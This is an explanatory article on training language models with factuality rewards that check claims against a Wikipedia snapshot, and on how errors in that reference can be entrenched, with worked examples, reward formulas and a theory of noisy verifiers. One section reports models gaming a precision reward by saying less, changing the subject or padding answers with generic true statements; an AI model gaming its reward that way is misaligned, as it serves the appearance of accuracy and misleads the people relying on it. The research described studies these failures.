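# Entrenched Errors When a Reference Corpus Becomes the Ground Truth for AI Training

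## How a reference corpus becomes the standard of truth

Language models often write fluent sentences that are false. One way to make them more accurate is to train them using a program that checks their claims against a reference corpus, a body of text that is often a copy of Wikipedia from a particular date. The model receives a factuality reward, a training signal that is higher when the program rates its claims as true or supported, which in practice means that they agree with the corpus. The corpus then serves as the ground truth, the answers that a training or testing procedure treats as correct, whether or not they are.

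Encyclopedias contain mistakes, and wherever the corpus has one, a reward for matching the corpus goes to the mistaken answer. People also publish text written by models, and some of it may end up in the encyclopedia or its sources, where it looks like new confirmation. An entrenched error is one that becomes harder to correct because systems trained or checked against it repeat it.

François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, became the first duke of Châtellerault, in France, in 1515. The summary table in Wikipedia's article on the dukedom wrongly gives his birth year as the year the title was created. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, use this case to explain a weakness in automatic fact-checking. If a model in training were asked when the dukedom began and correctly answered 1515,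 a program that checked the answer against the table would withhold the reward, but it would reward the answer 1492.

Only the training run in this example is invented. In one frozen copy of *Duke of Châtellerault*, the box at the top lists 1492 as the dukedom's creation date, but according to the text below it, the same man became a viscount, a lower rank, in February 1514. The text then dates the dukedom to 1515, so a program that retrieved that sentence instead of the box would have accepted the correct answer. Semnani and colleagues point out that fact-checking normally assumes a corpus is consistent, and the search may stop at the first passage that confirms or contradicts the claim.

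### Training with a verifier

The training method is reinforcement learning, which repeats a short loop over many questions. The model in training, called the policy, receives a question and writes several answers, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A verifier, which is a program or a second model, compares each answer with the reference and returns a 1 if the answer earns a reward or a 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

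Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, describe the usual way of turning rewards into adjustments. Each answer gets a score, its advantage, relative to the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the Châtellerault question, six of them 1515 and two of them 1492. If the faulty table is the reference, the two wrong answers get a reward of 1 and the six right ones get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each 1492 has an advantage of about +1.73 and each 1515 about −0.58. If an editor had corrected that one cell of the table beforehand, the advantages would have had the opposite signs, and the policy would have moved toward 1515 instead of 1492.

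A wrong entry can push the policy towards the wrong year only if the policy already produces that year some of the time. If all eight answers are 1515, every reward is 0, no answer is better than the average, and the question has no effect on the policy.

The formula does not refer to truth, and Gupta and Joshi observe that the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) define factual correctness as consistency with reliable sources and call their factuality reward a proxy for true correctness. The quality of that proxy depends on the sources.

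### A proof checker and an encyclopedia

Reinforcement learning with a verifier became well known through its use in mathematics and programming, where the verifier can be very strict. The strictest case is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. De Moura (2025), who created Lean, attributes its appeal to trust, because nobody has to guess whether a proof is sound if a machine verifies every step. It also does not matter who wrote the proof. In one project on Lean's website, AI systems write the mathematics and Lean's core program, the kernel, checks the proofs.

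As Gupta and Joshi note, the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to make sure that the statement captures the problem people had in mind, but a mathematician can check this by reading the statement.

A valid proof is itself the reason to accept a theorem, but an encyclopedia entry only reports something that happened elsewhere. The entry "1492", for example, reports an event at the French court, and comparing an answer with it shows only that two pieces of text agree. If the entry is wrong, even a careful comparison will not reveal the error. Unlike Lean, which can verify a theorem that nobody has proved before, a corpus cannot confirm a fact that nobody has written into it.

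Checking a model's claims against an encyclopedia is useful. Most invented facts contradict a decent reference work or are unsupported by it, and a developer who wants a model to stop inventing biographies has few cheaper tools. The problem is trusting this check as much as a proof checker deserves to be trusted.

### One corpus in three jobs

According to Semnani and colleagues, researchers use Wikipedia to train language models, to provide ground truth for systems that look up documents before they answer, and to supply the "gold" answers for tests of question answering and fact verification. A developer who also uses it to decide rewards relies on the same corpus for three things: the training text from which the model first picks up facts, the evidence the verifier uses, and the answer key, which is the list of reference answers for scoring a benchmark (a standard test) or a training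 question.

If the training text, the reward and the benchmark drew on different sources, each could expose a mistake in the others. A model that had learned 1492 from the training text might lose the reward when its answer was checked against a specialist history. A model that had learned 1492 from a bad reward would lose a point on a benchmark built from archival records. If all three rely on the same table, and the table wrongly gives 1492, the model is trained on the error, rewarded for repeating it and marked correct on the benchmark.

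Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and takes its answer key from the corpus, which is wrong on 20 of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 980, while a model that gives the corpus's answer every time scores 1,000. If training shifts a model from the correct answers to the corpus's answers, its developer sees an improvement of two percentage points, even though the model now answers 20 more questions incorrectly.

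The overlap is rarely complete. Training text includes a great deal besides Wikipedia, which is how a model might come to answer 1515, and some verifiers search the wider web. Other pages help only to the extent that they did not take their facts from Wikipedia.

### Errors in the corpus and errors in the checking

A verifier can reject a true answer because of a corpus error or a verifier error. A corpus error is a false statement in the reference corpus, like the year in the Châtellerault table. A verifier error is a wrong verdict reached when the corpus is right but the verifier misreads the evidence or fails to find it. If an editor corrected the table and the verifier still rejected 1515 because its search had returned a sentence about the duke's birth, that would be a verifier error. Gupta and Joshi draw a similar line between wrong reference labels and faults in the checker. They give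 a simple example of a checker fault, in which a program that matches strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different numbers.

Either fault can cause a false negative, where a true answer earns no reward, or a false positive, where a false answer earns one. The Châtellerault table causes both, depending on what the policy answers.

Verifier errors and corpus errors need different remedies. Better search and a more capable judging model reduce verifier errors, but they don't fix corpus errors and may make their effects worse. A flawless verifier would enforce every mistake in the corpus, while a careless one will sometimes overlook the faulty table and reward the correct answer, 1515, by accident.

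Other mismatches between an answer and a corpus look like corpus errors and are something else:

- An entry can be outdated. A snapshot is a copy of the corpus frozen at a given date, which researchers use so that others can reproduce their results; Semnani and colleagues worked from one dated 1 November 2024. It may name an official who has since left office. The statement was true when an editor wrote it, and adding a date to the question removes the conflict. A snapshot also preserves real errors after editors have corrected the live page.
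- A fact can be in dispute. Historians disagree about many dates, and a good article reports the disagreement. A reward of 1 or 0 has no room for that, so the verdict may go to whichever side the retrieved passage happens to present.
- A fact can be missing. One Wikipedia article has 1859 as the birth year of Jonathan Browning, half-brother of the gun designer John Browning. Semnani and colleagues found several other men of that name, including the designer's father, but no second passage with the half-brother's birth year. The correct label in such a case is "not enough information".

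Reward designs differ in how they treat claims that the reference corpus doesn't cover. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's reasoning into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one checkable piece of information, and gives credit only for those that a knowledge base supports. Chen and colleagues penalise only contradictions. A true claim missing from the corpus therefore earns no credit under *KnowRL*, but Chen and colleagues' method does not penalise it.

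### What Wikipedia undertakes to provide

Wikipedia's editors do not claim to guarantee that its content is true. An older version of its verifiability policy stated that "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". The less blunt 2024 wording requires that readers be able to check that material comes from a reliable published source. An editor who is certain of a fact may not add it until such a source has published it. Where reliable sources disagree, editors are to present the various positions and give each its due weight.

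That phrase drew objections. The essay *Verifiable but not false*, which Wikipedia hosts but has not adopted as policy, rejects the reading that the project is unconcerned with truth and discusses how editors can keep out known falsehoods. The objection is reasonable, since requiring good sources is mostly a way of getting things right, but the requirement is still a rule about sources. If every reliable publication repeated the wrong year, an article with that year would comply with the policy, and an editor with an unpublished charter from 1515 showing the correct year would have to wait for a reliable source to publish it. According to Wikipedia's *No disclaimers* guideline, the site's general disclaimer is that it "makes no guarantee of validity".

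The same policy forbids editors to use Wikipedia articles in any language as sources, along with websites that copy them and publications that rely on them. According to an explanatory essay on Wikipedia, this is because anyone can edit an article at any time, some errors go unnoticed for years, and another editor may undo a correction. The essay calls the forbidden practice circular sourcing. The term, along with its nickname "citogenesis", also covers a longer process in which another publication repeats a claim from a reference work, and the reference work then cites that publication as apparently independent support.

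So a developer who uses Wikipedia as ground truth treats it as more reliable than its own editors do. Wikipedia's ban on citing itself also works only if editors can tell where a text came from. They can fairly easily recognise a website that copies whole articles. But a magazine piece drafted with a model trained to agree with Wikipedia has different wording and a different publisher, and nothing visible connects it to the table with the wrong year. Rules about AI-written text address part of this problem, but they also depend on someone noticing that a model wrote the text.

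### The entrenchment argument in four steps

The claim that such training entrenches errors depends on four others. Any one of them could be false while the rest are true, and testing them requires different kinds of evidence.

1. The corpus contains errors. Expert reviewers can test this by comparing articles with what specialists know. Consistency audits, which search a corpus for statements that contradict one another, can cover far more text but see less: an audit can catch the Châtellerault table because another passage has the right year, and would miss a mistake that every passage shared.

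2. The reward trains those errors into the model. Mathematical analysis predicts when this should happen, and experiments that train models on deliberately wrong reference answers test it. The most telling comparison would take two copies of a model that starts out answering correctly, and train one against the faulty entry and the other against the corrected entry. The effect could be small. A corpus error matters only if some training question touches it, and a model might mainly learn a general habit, such as declining to answer when unsure, that leaves its belief about 1515 alone.

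3. Model output spreads the errors. Surveys of AI-written text in encyclopedias, and in the publications they cite, can show how much of it there is. Experiments in which researchers insert text into Wikipedia can show how long it lasts and whether it influences what people write elsewhere. Neither amounts to a count of spread errors, because AI-written text may be accurate, and where it is wrong the mistake may have nothing to do with the corpus.

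4. The spread text returns as support. Case reports of circular sourcing bear on this most directly, since they trace a particular false claim out of a reference work and back again. They can establish that the route exists. Showing that factuality rewards feed it would take a case in which the false claim also passed through a model trained on such a reward.

An editor who finds the right year can correct the table in a minute, and a developer who takes a new snapshot will then reward the answer 1515. If only the first two claims hold, the model will tell people 1492 until somebody retrains it, which is a temporary nuisance. The last two claims make the problem worse because Wikipedia settles disputes by published sources. An editor who tries to restore 1515 after the wrong year has spread may face a page of citations for 1492, and has to show that they all trace back to the table.

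## How factuality rewards score answers against a corpus

A program can easily compare one date with one cell of a table. But people also ask language models for biographies and explanations, and a single paragraph may contain thirty statements, some true and some false. Many factuality rewards therefore score an answer in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims. "François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and became a duke in 1515" becomes two claims, one for each date.
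2. A search program looks in the corpus for passages related to each claim.
3. A verifier, usually another language model, reads each claim beside the passages and decides whether they support it.
4. A formula combines the verdicts into one number, the reward.

Mistakes in splitting, searching and reading are verifier errors. A corpus error does its harm even when every step works.

### From grading to training

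Researchers first used these steps to grade models. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked several models to write biographies and scored each one with a simple fraction:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

A claim counts as "supported" if the knowledge source chosen by the grader supports it. Min and colleagues adopted this definition because sources often disagree. It assumes that the chosen source doesn't contradict itself, which they thought was reasonably true of Wikipedia's biographies. They picked 183 people who have Wikipedia articles and paid freelancers about $4 per AI-written biography to check its claims against the English edition. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, scored 71.5%. They also built an automatic version of the grading with an error rate below 2%, which made it affordable to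 grade thousands of answers.

For seven of 30 rejected PerplexityAI claims that were examined more closely, the freelancers had needed to read the whole page, often because it didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true. One such claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. So under this score, an omission from the corpus can count against a claim as heavily as a contradiction.

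In one of the 30 cases, Wikipedia was wrong. PerplexityAI had written that the film *Kick* won Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a first-time director. A table in Wikipedia correctly listed one award, but a sentence elsewhere in Wikipedia made the same false claim and cited a news article that did not support it. The freelancer rejected the claim, but a program that found the sentence before the table would have accepted it.

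One case in 30 is too few to estimate how often this happens. A bigger limitation is that the sample contains only rejected claims. If Wikipedia repeats an error consistently, the false claim is accepted and so falls outside the sample.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) used the grade as a training signal. They had a model write ten short biographies of each person, scored them all against Wikipedia, and marked the higher-scoring biography in each pair as preferred. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the other. If two biographies differed only in one date, and Wikipedia had that date wrong, the one that repeated the error would be preferred.

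The method worked well by its own measure. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, it cut the average number of incorrect claims per biography from 6.5 to 2.8 and raised the number of correct claims from 13.5 to 19.3. Tian and colleagues chose Wikipedia for its "relatively consistent and high quality" articles, and they acknowledge that the approach needs good reference texts, which niche subjects may lack.

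The researchers also tried a score that uses no corpus. A program turns each claim into a question, has a model answer it 20 times and measures how well the answers agree. If 70% of the answers give 1955 as the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's birth year and 30% give 1953, the claim scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Training with this score cut the errors in Llama 2's biographies to 3.7, a smaller improvement than with the corpus-based score. The score cannot pass on a mistake from a reference corpus, but it favours whatever the model already answers consistently, which may include mistakes from its original training text.

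### Scoring new answers during training

Direct preference optimization uses a fixed set of answers collected in advance. The reinforcement learning loop instead scores new answers as the policy changes, so the policy has more chances to learn what the verifier accepts.

In *KnowRL*, Ren and colleagues check the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer against English Wikipedia as it stood on 1 November 2023. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, does the checking. The reward has three parts:

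reward = format + correctness + supported claims / all claims

The format reward is +1 if the answer has the required layout and −1 if it doesn't. The correctness reward is +2 for a right final answer, +1 for an explicit refusal to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. The Wikipedia term can change the total by at most 1, compared with 3 for the answer key.

One of the models Ren and colleagues trained was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, its percentages work out as 234 wrong answers before training and 173 afterwards. Refusals rose from 61 to 122 while right answers stayed at 5, so the model made fewer errors by declining more often.

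The Wikipedia term accounted for little of this. When Ren and colleagues rewarded only the format, the model gave 222 wrong answers, and when they added the Wikipedia term without the correctness term, it gave 242. A likely reason for the increase is that the Wikipedia term gives no reward for declining to answer but can reward well-supported reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

Long answers pose another problem, because there is usually no answer key. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, check claims against Google Search results instead of an encyclopedia. They use VeriScore, a descendant of FActScore, and made it fast enough for training by running its steps in parallel, which cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. If F is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims, their reward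 is:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J

The first term is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. The second rewards detail. J is 1 if a judging model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and J matter. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Each extra term is there because models can game a reward for precision alone. A model can raise its precision by saying less, since one fact is easier to get right than fifty, or by changing the subject. In an early experiment, Xilun Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

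In their tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, training on precision alone raised it from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a separate judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail raised precision to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with true but general statements. The version they recommend drops the detail reward and keeps the judge, and it reached 68.1% precision and a 54.4% preference rate.

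A model can earn reward by changing the subject on almost any question, so it has many more chances to learn that habit than to learn a particular corpus error, which is rewarded only on questions that involve it. Reward gaming therefore shows how strongly models adapt to a verifier, but it is weaker evidence that they would learn scattered factual mistakes.

### Penalising only contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Tong Chen and colleagues use a simpler reward. An answer scores 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved passages, and 0 otherwise. The verifier reads the whole answer at once, without splitting it into claims.

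For each training question, Tong Chen and colleagues searched Google in advance and stored up to ten web pages as evidence. They dropped questions with fewer than three pages, which removes some obscure subjects on which a single faulty page would decide the reward, although three pages can share a mistake. The search terms are a weaker point because they came from the answers in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models. A search based on a model's answer may favour pages that agree with it.

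A binary reward also changes the effect of a corpus error. If an answer makes thirty true claims and one of them, a date, contradicts a faulty entry, the precision term above falls from 30/31 to 29/31, or from about 0.97 to 0.94. The binary reward falls from 1 to 0. But the model can recover the full reward by leaving the date out, so the binary reward doesn't particularly favor stating the wrong date. A reward for supported claims does, because the wrong date would count as a supported claim, while leaving the date out would earn nothing.

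The results suggest that models often leave things out. Training reduced the average number of claims in biographies by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time. When Tong Chen and colleagues made it guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. The model could have switched from right to wrong on some questions and from wrong to right on others, leaving the average almost the same, but these results show no sign that the reward taught it many new claims, true or false.

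The size of these effects depends on the model, since a reward that barely changes a model can't entrench many errors in it. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) reran both the VeriScore reward and the binary reward while testing their own method in *Only Say What You Know*. On a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, Qwen3-8B went from 65.6 before training to 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with the binary one. Llama 3.1 rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward.

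Another option is to check claims before training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning (2025)* extracts claims from the original model's answers, verifies them once and puts them on a checklist. During training, the policy earns rewards for covering the checklist, and a small model trained on the same verified claims scores the policy's statements without search. This saves time, but a false claim that passed the first check could affect both the checklist and the small model.

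### CorVer, a reward that counts words in Wikipedia

Training that mostly makes a model more cautious poses limited danger, since a model spreads no errors when it declines to answer. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents CorVer, which instead penalizes refusals as much as wrong answers. CorVer's Wikipedia reward uses no judging model.

A small language model first reduces each sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Philadelphia Flyers", "won" and "Stanley Cup". The program discards the relation and keeps the main words of the subject and object. It then counts the places in a fixed snapshot of Wikipedia where all those words occur near one another. The limit on distance is 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the matches can be in different paragraphs. The count determines the reward for the sentence:

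| Times the words occur together | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

If the program can't find a usable pair of names or the search fails, the reward is 0.

Fan and colleagues justify this with an audit of 700 sentences that Llama 3.1 had written in answer to factual questions. They checked the sentences by hand, using web searches. Only 24% of the sentences with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. The count therefore correlates with accuracy, but about one in five of the high-count sentences was false and would have earned +0.1, while about one in four of the zero-count sentences was true and would have lost 0.2.

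One of their own examples shows how a false detail can be rewarded. Asked when Philadelphia last won the Stanley Cup, ice hockey's championship, a model correctly named the Flyers and 1975. It added that the team beat the Buffalo Sabres with a victory in game 5 on 19 May, but the series ended with game 6 on 27 May. That sentence still earned +0.1 because the program checked only the pair "the team" and "Buffalo Sabres", for which it counted more than 16,000 matches.

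### When a common error earns more than a rare truth

Suppose a question asks who the first duke of Châtellerault was, and all 16 answers name the right man. Eight add that the dukedom dates from 1492, which is false, and eight that it dates from 1515, which is correct. Suppose also that the false date is more common in the snapshot, with "Châtellerault" occurring near "1492" at 25 places and near "1515" at only 3.

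These counts are invented, but the imbalance has a plausible cause. The program ignores the relation, so any passage that correctly gives 1492 as the duke's year of birth also counts in favour of 1492 as the year of the dukedom. Correcting the faulty table would remove only one of the matches for 1492.

CorVer gives 2 points for a correct final answer and 1 for the right format. The sentence with the false date then totals 2 + 1 + 0.1 = 3.1, and the sentence with the true date totals 2 + 1 − 0.1 = 2.9. The training algorithm magnifies this small difference because it subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If these sentences were the only text scored, the average would be 3.0 and the standard deviation 0.1, so the false date would have an advantage of +1 and the true date −1. A group with half the final answers right and half wrong would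 produce the same advantages.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that scoring by counts can reward false claims and penalise rare facts. They first reply that a separate reward for correct answers keeps training directed towards correct answers. This holds when the question asks for the disputed fact and the answer key is right. If the question were "When did the dukedom begin?" and the key said 1515, the true answer would total 2.9 and the false one −1 + 1 + 0.1 = 0.1. If the key had copied the faulty table, the true answer would total −0.1 and the false one 3.1.

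The reply also doesn't cover background statements, since the answer key checks only the final answer. When every final answer in a group is right, the count may be the main difference between the answers. Such groups probably occur regularly, because the training questions were chosen to include some that a model had already mastered. A penalty for drifting from the original model limits how far any of these rewards can move it.

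### What the counts add, and the circularity of judges

CorVer improved accuracy on all five main benchmarks for all six models that Fan and colleagues trained, with average gains of 4.6 to 11.3 percentage points. Average accuracy for the smallest model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, rose from 30.3% to 37.7%. It reached only about 32.5% when training omitted either the Wikipedia counts or the reward for correct answers, so both contributed to the gain.

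Accuracy on PopQA rose even for rare subjects, by an average of 7.0 points for the least popular quarter, compared with 12.3 points for the most popular quarter. Fan and colleagues suggest that penalties for unfamiliar pairs may have stopped the models from inventing connections.

The models cannot have learned most of this one fact at a time. A typical run used at most 300 different questions, while the five benchmarks together contain about 41,000. The training must have changed some general habit, perhaps how much the models prefer familiar pairings of names. A run of this size is therefore unlikely to teach a model many individual errors from Wikipedia. But a preference for familiar pairings could make a model more likely to repeat popular misconceptions that never came up in training, and average accuracy would not show whether it did.

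Fan and colleagues also tried a version that put the relation back. When a pair had a high count, this version ran a second search that included the words for the relation, and lowered the reward if it found nothing. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was 61.3%, which was 4.9 points lower than with the simpler method. However, they ran each version only once, and the second search looked for extra words without testing whether any passage stated the claim, so the result doesn't show that a proper check of the relation would fail.

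Their second reply is that using a language model as a judge is also circular. If the judge and the policy learned from similar text, they may lack the same facts, so the judge may approve the policy's guesses. Fan and colleagues cite three false statements that GPT-4o-mini accepted and CorVer rejected. One gave the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, a place in New York State, as 11777 instead of 11779. The wrong code never appears near "Ronkonkoma" in the snapshot, so the count was zero.

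Three chosen examples can't establish which method makes more mistakes, and Fan and colleagues present the circularity as a hypothesis. The worry is reasonable for judges that rely on memory. Counting depends less on the judge's memory, but it isn't independent of the policy's, because Wikipedia is also common training text. The policy may already be familiar with an error that appears often there, and the count would then confirm it. Counting is also fast, which makes it attractive to developers. On two of the models, training with CorVer took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes, compared with 10 to 19 hours for the four rival methods.

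### When the reward and the test use the same source

Whether a benchmark could expose errors learned from the corpus depends on where its verdicts come from. The methods above differ in this respect:

| Work | Evidence behind the reward | One of the tests | Evidence behind the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Wikipedia | Biographies | Wikipedia |
| Ren and colleagues | Wikipedia and an answer key | SimpleQA | The benchmark's answer key |
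| Xilun Chen and colleagues | Google Search | Six sets of long answers | Google Search |
| Tong Chen and colleagues | Stored web pages | Biographies | Retrieved documents |
| Fan and colleagues | Wikipedia and an answer key | Reasoning about multi-step questions | Wikipedia |

The overlap between training and evaluation is most direct in Tian and colleagues' work, which used FActScore with Wikipedia both to choose the preferred biographies and to grade the trained model. If training replaced a true date with a false one from Wikipedia, their results would count one fewer error. Such replacements can't explain much of the fall from 6.5 incorrect claims to 2.8 unless Wikipedia's biographies are far less accurate than generally believed, but the scores don't measure how many replacements occurred.

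Fan and colleagues used Wikipedia in a similar way to check whether CorVer had made a model's reasoning more factual. The share of supported claims rose from 83.7% to 85.0%. The search and scoring were separate from the counts used in training, but the evidence again came from a Wikipedia snapshot, dated April 2023. The gain was only 1.3 points, so even a few learned errors could noticeably affect it.

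Benchmarks of short questions have the same blind spot when their answer keys come from Wikipedia or its companion database, Wikidata. The size of the problem depends on how many entries in the key are wrong, which researchers have measured for some benchmarks.

Xilun Chen and colleagues trained with one set of checking models and tested with another, because a model might adapt to the quirks of its verifier. This guards against verifier errors, but both sets searched Google, so a false statement that ranks highly there could mislead both. To detect errors learned from the corpus, a developer would need questions on which the corpus is known to be wrong, with correct answers established from other sources, and would have to compare the model's answers before and after training.

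All these experiments used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They show what the rewards do under research conditions, but they are not evidence of how companies train their largest commercial systems.

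## Theory: what training does when the reference is wrong

Suppose the policy, when asked what year the dukedom of Châtellerault began, only ever answers 1515 or 1492. Training makes one answer more common and the other less common. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out which answer wins when the verifier makes mistakes.

Their result depends on two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the verifier rewards, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it rewards. The difference between them is J, which statisticians call Youden's index:

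J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and −1 for a verifier that is always wrong. A verifier that rewards 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7.

### How the share of wrong answers changes

Let p be the share of the policy's answers to this question that are wrong. Rad and colleagues derive an equation for how p changes during training:

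dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

- dp/dt is the speed of the change. If it is negative, wrong answers are becoming rarer.
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the policy.
- σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the divisor in the advantage formula.
- p² × (1 − p)² is largest when half the answers are wrong, and it is zero when all are right or all are wrong, so a policy that nearly always gives the same answer changes slowly.

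Everything except J is positive as long as the policy gives both right and wrong answers, so the sign of J decides the direction. Wrong answers shrink towards nothing if J is above zero and crowd out right ones if it is below. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. The size of J affects only the speed. With a J of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

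Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They checked each program with tests and then randomly flipped some of the results. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
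| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, too few to show whether the model with a J of 0.3 would eventually have caught up with the others. The collapse at −0.1 is much steeper than expected for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be because failing models write longer programs, and the training software gave no reward to any program it had to cut off.

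### One wrong entry in a good reference

In that experiment, a right answer that lost its reward on one attempt might well have earned it on the next. But when the error is in the corpus, the verifier rejects 1515 every time. Rad and colleagues did not study reference corpora, so what follows is an inference from their equation.

Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong, the verifier makes no other mistakes, and the policy is equally accurate on every question. Across all questions, the verifier rewards 97% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.94. A developer who saw this figure would expect training to go well.

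But the algorithm compares answers only with other answers to the same question, so its effect depends on J for each question, not on the average of 0.94 over the set. On 97% of the questions the verifier is perfect and J is 1. On the Châtellerault question it rejects every correct answer of 1515 and rewards every wrong answer of 1492, so J is 0 − 1 = −1.

Rad and colleagues give an exact solution of the equation for a perfect verifier, and reversing one sign gives the solution for J = −1. The table applies both solutions to a policy that starts out right 70% of the time. One unit of training is the time the faulty entry takes to lower the policy's accuracy to 50%.

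| Units of training | Right answers, correct entry | Right answers, faulty entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 83% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 10% |
| 12 | 99% | 1% |

A verifier whose reference gives the wrong year rewards that year and rejects all others, so the policy learns the incorrect 1492 as thoroughly as it would have learned the correct 1515. If every question started at 70%, average accuracy would rise to about 96% after 12 units of training. That improvement is real, but the average hides the 3% of questions on which the policy has gone from mostly right to almost always wrong.

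In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with verifiers whose mistakes followed a pattern. The overall error rate did not predict the outcome, which supports the warning about averages. Training could collapse completely even when the false-positive rate was very low at the start.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found less damage from programming tests that accept some wrong programs. Over 400 training steps, the share of rewards going to those programs stayed flat, and accuracy on other problems ended only 0.2 percentage points lower than with stricter tests. The equation suggests why a faulty reference entry could do more harm. A weak test usually accepts the correct program too, so the reward favors neither program, whereas a table with the wrong year also rejects the right one.

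### When the prediction fails

Suppose the policy has more than two answers to choose from, and gives 1515 in 60% of its answers, 1492 in 10% and various other wrong years in 30%. The faulty entry rewards a quarter of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, so J starts at −0.25 and falls towards −1 as 1492 spreads. Strictly, the equation no longer applies, because it holds only when the verifier's mistakes depend solely on whether an answer is right, as Gupta and Joshi point out. It applies again if 1492 is treated as the "right" answer. J is then 1, and 1492 takes over. In the fuller version of Rad and colleagues' model, the rejected answers also drift towards equal shares. 1515 therefore loses its lead over the other rejected years, and asking the model many times would not reliably recover it.

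The faulty entry has no effect on a policy that never answers 1492, but a policy that gives that answer 1% of the time will include it in about 8% of groups of eight answers. When only one answer in a group is 1492, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. The equation still predicts that accuracy will fall slowly at first. A policy that begins 99% right takes about 11 times as long to fall to 50% as one that begins 70% right, and a short training run could end well before then.

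Training is therefore most likely to entrench errors that the policy already makes fairly often. These may well include errors from Wikipedia, a common training text.

Rad and colleagues' theory includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, which they left out of their experiments. With this penalty, when J is negative, the share of wrong answers settles between its original level and 100%, and it gets closer to 100% as the penalty gets weaker. The penalty also stops the policy from becoming completely accurate when J is positive.

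The equation's largest simplification is to treat each question separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for every question, so what it learns from one can change its answer to another. Training on questions about the duke's life might favour 1515, since a man born in 1492 could hardly have been made a duke for his service in the year he was born.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied this kind of pull in small models trained from scratch on mathematical text. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, though smaller models showed no such preference. When all the wrong solutions to a type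 of problem followed one false rule, models of every size gave the correct solution between 44% and 49%. Training partly filtered out one other kind of false rule, so consistency alone does not determine whether an error is learned.

These models learned by predicting text and received no rewards, so the evidence is indirect. It suggests that a network is less likely to learn an isolated error than a repeated one. If a program had copied each holder's birth year into the field for the title's creation in hundreds of tables, the network could learn this as a rule, and the other questions would then reinforce the answer 1492.

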